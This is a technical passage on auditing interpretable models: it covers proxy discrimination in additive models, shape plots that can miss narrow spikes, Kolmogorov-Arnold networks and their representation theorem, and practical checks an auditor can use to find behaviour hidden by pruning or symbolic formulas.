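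$$d(U,Z)=1-\frac{H(U\mid Z)+H(Z\mid U)}{H(U,Z)}$$

which is the mutual information of $U$ and $Z$ divided by their joint entropy. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For influence, they give one randomly chosen person the value of $U$ that belongs to another and record how often the decision changes:

$$\iota=P\big(\text{decision}(x,U(x))\neq\text{decision}(x,U(x'))\big)$$

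The auditor chooses a threshold for each measure and flags every $U$ that reaches both.

Comparing outcomes between groups isn't enough. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that favors mostly white ZIP codes but also approves people who have little interest in a loan and would probably turn one down. These extra approvals can mask the link between approval and race, but a test of the ZIP code term would find it.

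Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that a notion of proxy use should have. Their own definition depends on how a program is written, so it can give different results for two additive models with identical outputs. A proxy may also be spread over several curves. Twenty curves have more than a million possible sums, so it is sensible to start with features that correlate with the protected attribute.

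The association measure can give low values for finely graded curves. If a curve has 100 equally common values, 50 found only in one group and 50 only in the other, its value identifies a person's group with certainty. But $d$ is only 1/log₂ 100, or about 0.15, because knowing the group still leaves 50 possible values. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose a two-way measure so that a whole ZIP code wouldn't count as a proxy if only its last digit indicates race. For an audit, it is safer to also train a small classifier to predict the protected attribute from the curve's contribution alone.

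A person has to decide whether a flagged proxy is acceptable. Income, for instance, may be associated with health and still be a legitimate factor in a credit decision. The method also assumes that the model's owner supplies accurate information and doesn't try to evade the test.

### Gaps between the plotted points

A plot can completely miss a dependence on the last digit of a ZIP code. If the model treats the code as a number from 0 to 99,999 and the software draws 500 points at 0, 200, 400 and so on, every plotted ZIP code ends in 0. A curve that depends only on the last digit then appears as a flat line.

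Narrow spikes can disappear for the same reason. If the plotted points are $200 apart, a spike $50 wide at a random position has a 75% chance of falling between two of them. Such a spike could make a lender reject everyone with an income between $48,310 and $48,360, and the plot would look normal.

Neural additive models can learn such shapes because their designers wanted them to fit sudden jumps, which occur in real medical data. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, so Agarwal and colleagues built a unit called ExU:

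$$h(x)=f\big(e^{w}(x-b)\big)$$

A small change in the learned number $w$ changes the slope a lot. If a feature with a range of 100,000 is scaled to run from −1 to 1, a unit needs a slope of 50,000 to switch from 0 to 1 over a single step, and a $w$ of about 10.8 gives that slope.

Two networks were tested on data with 100 input values, each given its own random probability of a "yes". The network with ordinary units learned a fairly smooth curve, while the one with ExU units reproduced the jumps in probability between neighbouring values. On the intensive-care data, models with jumpy and smooth curves had nearly the same AUC, about 0.829, so comparing AUCs couldn't show which jumps were real. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary units performed better in practice.

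An auditor can check a function of one variable completely. If the feature takes whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, she can evaluate all 100,000. For a tree-based curve, she can print the full list of steps. Agarwal and colleagues' ExU networks have one layer of 1,024 units, each capped between 0 and 1, so each unit bends at two places, $b$ and $b+e^{-w}$. The curve is therefore made of straight segments with at most 2,048 known bends, and its highest and lowest values must lie at a bend or at an end of the range. She should also evaluate special codes that the plot may leave out, such as −1 for a missing value.

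A complete curve may still be hard to read. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that the plots of generalized additive models (GAMs) range from smooth curves to steps, depending on the model and its settings, and that some are harder to interpret than others. Di Cecco argues that strictly banning interactions can make this worse, because the model may fit jagged curves to make up for the missing terms.

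Di Cecco instead penalizes interactions in an ordinary network without banning them. On California Housing, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. The resulting plots may be smoother, but unlike an additive model, the network is not exactly the sum of its curves. The 91% is an average over pairs of rows, so a rare combination of features could still have a large effect.

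### Whether different methods find the same curves

If the curves are meant to describe both the model and the world, different ways of fitting them should give similar results. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many algorithms on real and simulated data and found that equally accurate models could differ or even contradict each other. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. Chang and colleagues judged tree-based models the most trustworthy.

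Di Cecco's results are more encouraging. Four procedures, fitted to California Housing, produced similar curves wherever data was plentiful:

| Procedure | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 0.388 |
| Separate networks, refitted in turn to what the others leave unexplained | 0.380 |
| One shared network, read one feature at a time | 0.376 |
| Many small decision trees with one split each | 0.338 |

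The curves diverged mainly at extreme values, where there were few districts to learn from. Di Cecco concludes that the procedures reached a single solution, but this calls for some caution because the trees had clearly lower errors than the networks. An additive model consists only of its curves, so the two sets of curves must have differed enough to affect accuracy. Di Cecco attributes the trees' advantage to sharp geographic boundaries, which trees represent easily.

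Di Cecco also warns that two of the features, average rooms and average bedrooms, have a correlation above 0.8. Agreement about their separate curves may reflect a shared preference for smoothness more than evidence in the data. Correlation can also make curves disagree, so disagreement where data is plentiful doesn't always mean that a procedure failed to converge, although Di Cecco suggests it does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two models attributed the same effect to different features and predicted about equally well.

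Comparing additive models is useful to an auditor even when she doesn't care about the true curves. She can fit two or three to the developer's training data and overlay their curves on the deployed model's. If only the deployed model has a dip at a common value of some feature, she should ask the developer where it came from.

### Additive models over learned concepts

None of these problems is leakage in the strict sense. A column labeled "ZIP code" contains only ZIP codes, and its curve depends on nothing else. Readers can see which input the curve uses, but they may not realize that ZIP code stands in for race, or that another curve cancels its effect.

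Agarwal and colleagues suggest using additive models on learned features, such as a score that a network has computed from an image. The curve for that score shows exactly how the model uses it, but the score may carry more information than its name indicates, as it can in a concept bottleneck model.

A flexible curve can make a leak easier to use. In the earlier knee example, the bone-spur score was 0.9 or 0.2 for severe knees and 0.8 or 0.1 for mild ones. A single linear weight can't separate severe from mild, but a curve that is high at 0.2 and 0.9 and low at 0.1 and 0.8 separates them perfectly.

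Such a curve would also reveal the leak. If the score were an accurate probability of bone spurs and carried no other information, the chance of a severe knee in that clinic would be 0.25 plus half the score, so the curve should rise steadily. A zigzag means that the score carries information about something besides bone spurs, or that the model has fitted noise.

Leaks that involve two scores are harder to see. In the example of cats and dogs, the label depended on whether "fur" scored slightly higher than "tail". An additive model could pick up this difference with two steep straight lines, one rising and one falling. Neither line has a suspicious bend, so the auditor would still have to round the scores and check whether the predictions change.

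## Auditing Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

An auditor can check a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) with one layer and one output as she would any additive model. In a deeper network, the later curves take unnamed hidden sums as inputs, so she can look up a later curve's output at 0.3 without knowing what 0.3 stands for.

A hidden sum has no label until somebody gives it one, so until then it can't leak in the strict sense. The concern is that a network could hide behavior even from a reader who can see every curve. This concern is based on what these networks can express, since there seem to be no published measurements of leakage or hidden behavior in them.

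### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues build the function on each edge from a fixed curve and an adjustable spline:

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_iB_i(x)$$

The $B_i$ are overlapping bumps along a grid, and training sets their heights $c_i$. A cubic spline on $G$ intervals has $G+3$ heights.

They then simplify the network until a person can read it. During training, one penalty shrinks the average size of the curves and another encourages each layer to rely on only a few curves. Pruning deletes every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has an average size of 0.01 or less. Finally, the user replaces each remaining curve with a familiar function $f$, such as a sine or a logarithm, and the software finds the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that make $c\,f(ax+b)+d$ fit the curve best.

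In one demonstration, they generated data from $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ and trained a network with five hidden nodes and 15 curves. Pruning left one hidden node and three curves, shaped like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After the replacement and some further training, the software printed $1.0e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$, which is correct.

Liu and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are interpretable because a user can see and change every part of them. Ordinary symbolic regression, which searches for a formula directly, tends to succeed or fail without intermediate results to inspect. A KAN can also compute a formula in a way its builders didn't expect. Liu and colleagues had planned on five layers for adding two velocities in relativity, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, but the trained network needed only two. In hindsight, two were enough because the formula equals $\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v)$,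 a shortcut that physicists call rapidity. A reader who had never heard of rapidity might have found five layers easier to follow, and the researchers concede that such compression can make interpretation subtle.

They also trained a KAN to predict a number from knot theory, the signature of a knot, from 17 other properties. The KAN had about 200 parameters and was 81.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for an earlier Google DeepMind network with about 300,000. An ordinary network with 60 parameters later reached 80%, so small size isn't special to KANs. The plots showed that the signature depended mostly on the real part of one property, while DeepMind's analysis had pointed to the imaginary part. Further tests supported the KAN result, with the real part alone giving 65.0% accuracy and the imaginary part alone 43.8%.

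The formulas were less tidy. A network with three curves gave a formula that was 62.6% accurate. With eight curves, accuracy rose to 84.0%, but the formula nested exponentials inside exponentials and included a sine, a tangent and an arctangent. Mathematicians had already found a short fraction that was 83.1% accurate. Liu and colleagues got a similar fraction, with 82.8% accuracy, only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials.

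### A theorem that covers every continuous function

The design takes its name from a theorem of the 1950s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. For every continuous function of $n$ variables between 0 and 1, there are continuous functions of one variable, $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,p}$, such that

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

With two inputs, this takes ten inner functions and five outer ones.

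The theorem covers every continuous function, so building a model from one-variable functions and sums puts almost no restriction on what it computes and doesn't show that it is interpretable. Even an image classifier that nobody understands can be rewritten exactly in this form. In some versions of the theorem, the inner functions don't depend on $f$. A model of house prices and a model of arthritis could then have identical first-layer curves and differ only in what they did with the resulting unnamed sums.

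*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) shows how one sum can hold several inputs. One curve puts a zero after each digit of the first input, so 0.27 becomes 0.2070. Another puts a zero before each digit of the second input, so 0.94 becomes 0.0904. The two results add up to 0.2974, whose first and third digits give the first input and whose second and fourth give the second. A single later function can therefore compute anything from the two inputs, such as their product or a special answer for one particular pair. On a plot, the first curve looks like a staircase with ten nearly flat steps, and a reader would have little reason to suspect that it preserves every digit.

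This toy map is discontinuous. Its first curve is at about 0.209 for inputs just below 0.3 and jumps to 0.3 when the input reaches 0.3. The theorem's inner functions are continuous but very irregular. Schmidt-Hieber likens them to the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 but is flat almost everywhere. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes a version based on digit grids. With ten-digit grids, bringing two inputs ten times closer only halves the guaranteed limit on the distance between their outputs. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that such erratic functions make the result less interpretable, and that even curves made of straight segments can have very many segments.

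### The dispute over the theorem

In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called Kolmogorov's theorem "irrelevant" to neural networks in the title of an article. Věra Kůrková replied with an article titled "Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant". Schmidt-Hieber attributes the original skepticism to several problems. Kolmogorov's proof offered little insight into how the representation works, the inner functions are rough, and the outer functions can vary wildly even when $f$ is smooth.

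Researchers had usually read the theorem as describing a network with two hidden layers. Schmidt-Hieber argues that it is more natural to read it as describing a deep network, with most layers devoted to the inner function. His network extracts the inputs' binary digits one at a time. If a number is at least 1/2, its first digit is 1. The network subtracts that digit's contribution, doubles what is left and repeats. For a function that never changes faster than its inputs, ten digits per input are enough to keep the approximation error below 0.002.

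A final stage then looks up the answer, and it needs the most units. With $K$ digits for each of $d$ inputs, it needs $2^{Kd}+1$. Two inputs with five digits each need 1,025 units, but ten such inputs need more than $10^{15}$. Packing every input into one number is therefore practical only for a few inputs at low precision.

Liu and colleagues accept that the functions in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem may be too irregular to learn. But they argue that functions in science and daily life are often smooth and built from a few simple parts, and that a network can have more than the theorem's two layers. For instance, $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$ can be represented with smooth functions in three layers, but perhaps not in two.

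### What splines rule out and depth lets back in

A spline on a coarse grid can't reproduce the digit map. Each cubic piece has at most two turning points, so a spline with five intervals has at most ten, and a reader can inspect them all. In a shallow network, this seriously limits what the curves can hide.

Extra layers remove the limit. The curve $4x(1-x)$ is a single hump, which one cubic piece can represent exactly. Ten layers that each apply this curve produce a function with 512 humps. This function maps 0.300 to about 0.04 and 0.301 to about 0.62, although the plot for each layer shows only a single hump.

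Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, proves a general result of this kind. Even if the designer fixes the splines' degree and grid in advance, large enough KANs can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. When the available nonlinear curve is a polynomial, the proof first uses it to build a squaring function. Squaring gives multiplication, because

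$$fg=\frac{(f+g)^2-f^2-g^2}{2}$$

and multiplication and addition together give every polynomial. The result concerns what these networks can represent, and training may never find the more devious functions.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that approximating every function in a broad smooth class to a fixed accuracy takes a number of spline coefficients that grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues' more favorable rate applies only to functions that already have a smooth KAN form. The lower bound helps an auditor somewhat, because a small network with many inputs can't approximate every function in the class. But a hidden rule may be simple, and a few curves could be enough to single out one unusual kind of applicant.

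Ni and colleagues also rely on an earlier proof that a KAN made only of splines can be rewritten exactly as an ordinary network. For a KAN with cubic splines, five intervals and five nodes per layer, the ordinary network needs at most 300 units per layer and twice the depth. In their experiments, KANs had a strong advantage when each nonlinear part of the target depended on a single input, a kind of target that an additive model can already represent. The advantage could shrink sharply when a part combined several inputs, and ordinary networks often did better on such targets at small parameter counts.

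### How stable the recovered formulas are

A scientist who reads a law off a network would want another training run to give the same law. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano et al., 2026) tests this on ten physics equations with known answers. The standard method replaces each curve separately with the best-fitting of 25 kinds of function. The paper's alternative tries each candidate inside the whole network, briefly retrains the network and keeps the candidate with the lowest overall error. The table shows the formulas' mean squared test error over three random seeds, with standard deviations. The seeds also changed the split between training and test data.

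| Equation | Curve by curve | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy (I.13.4) | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.74 ± 0.39 |
| Friction (I.12.1) | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.023 |
| Gravitation (I.9.18) | 0.140 ± 0.215 | 0.00029 ± 0.00015 |
| Bohr magneton (II.34.29a) | 0.00072 ± 0.00012 | 0.00064 ± 0.00035 |

For kinetic energy, the standard deviation is so large relative to the average that one of the three runs, with an error of about 3,900, must account for nearly all of the total. But when Sovrano and colleagues varied the network's width and the pruning settings, the median error of the standard method was still 69.4, compared with 0.64 for their own, so the problem wasn't limited to one run. Across the ten equations, a version of their method had the lowest median error on seven. On the other three, the lowest was from the standard method with its splines replaced by another kind of curve.

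The instability arises partly because different functions can look alike over the range of the data. Between −1 and 1, the bell curve $e^{-x^2}$ and the wave $0.613+0.387\cos(2.256x)$ differ by less than 0.005, but at $x=3$ the bell curve is almost 0 and the wave is about 0.96. Small errors in one replacement can also grow as they pass through later curves. Trying candidates inside the network catches more of these errors, but testing 25 candidates for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per curve.

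Sovrano and colleagues measured stability by test error, which doesn't show how often two runs produced the same formula. They also didn't test heavy noise. Somvanshi, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, write that KANs perform worse in noisy settings, but this concerns accuracy, not whether noise changes the formula a reader would recover.

The curves aren't unique either. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that centering the curves still leaves their scale undetermined. If a developer doubles every curve leading into a node and adjusts the outgoing curve to halve its input, this changes the plots without affecting the predictions.

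### What pruning discards

Pruning doesn't seem to reduce average accuracy much. Liu and colleagues report test errors for 27 physics equations, and their best pruned network had a lower error than their best unpruned one on 14 of them. The pruned and unpruned networks were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show what pruning removed from any particular network.

The pruning rule can remove a response to rare inputs. Suppose a hidden node has one active incoming curve, which equals 5 for one input in 1,000 and 0 for the rest. The curve's average size is 0.005, so the default rule deletes the node. Even without pruning, a reader would probably miss the curve, because the software fades small curves and would draw this one at about 1.5% of full strength. The pruned network no longer has the behavior, but if the developer deploys the original and shows people the pruned diagram, they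 won't see behavior that the deployed network still has.

The rule also depends on the arbitrary scale of the curves. Dividing a node's incoming curves by 1,000 and multiplying the input of its outgoing curves by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged. But this shrinks the average size of the incoming curves from, say, 1 to 0.001, so pruning deletes the node even though it affects the predictions as much as before.

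Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, remove connections during training instead. Each connection has a gate, and every open gate adds a penalty of $\ln(n)/n$ to the loss, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.007. A connection that only corrects an error of 2 on a single example lowers the mean squared error by 0.004, so removing it lowers the total loss. They found that removing connections wasn't enough by itself, but that also having training select which layer gives the final output produced much smaller networks with similar or better accuracy. Removing layers should particularly help people reading the network, since each layer removed means one less set of unnamed sums.

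### Testing a network and its formula

The auditor should first find out whether the developer uses the full network, the pruned network or the formula to make decisions. If it is the formula, she can audit only the formula. If the developer deploys a network and offers the formula as its explanation, the formula is a second model that approximates the first. Rudin criticized this arrangement in explanations of black boxes.

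The auditor should then run the network and the formula on the same held-out inputs, subtract one output from the other and treat the difference as unexplained behavior. An average can make this difference look harmless. Suppose the two agree on 9,990 cases out of 10,000 and differ by 5 on the other ten. If the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 2, the formula still accounts for 99.4% of their variance. She should therefore sort the cases by the size of the difference and look for something the worst ones share.

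Unusual inputs need a separate test because the network and the formula can give different results for them. Outside its grid, a spline falls to zero and leaves only the fixed part of the edge function, while a sine in the formula keeps oscillating. A hidden sum can leave its grid even when every input is within its normal range. For example, two curves might each reach 1 in training but never for the same patient, so their sum never exceeds 1.2. If both reached 1 for a new patient, the sum would be 2. The auditor can record the range of every hidden sum on the training data and flag any new case with a sum outside its range.

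Next, she should refit the network and extract the formula again with other seeds. Three runs are too few, because if a third of runs go badly wrong, all three will still look fine 30% of the time. With ten runs, that falls to less than 2%. She should compare the formulas' values on ordinary and unusual inputs rather than how they are written, because the same function can be written in different ways, such as $xy$ and $\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$. To look for rare behavior, she can also remove one curve at a time from the deployed network and record the largest change in any prediction, since an average could hide a large change on a few inputs.

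Finally, the auditor should count the curves that a reader has to combine. A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of ten nodes and one output has 310 curves, and each input can affect the output through 100 routes. An additive model with the same inputs has 20 curves and one route per input. Eight curves already produced an unwieldy formula for knots. The auditor could give a domain expert the plots and a few new cases, and ask the expert to predict which way the output will move when one input changes.
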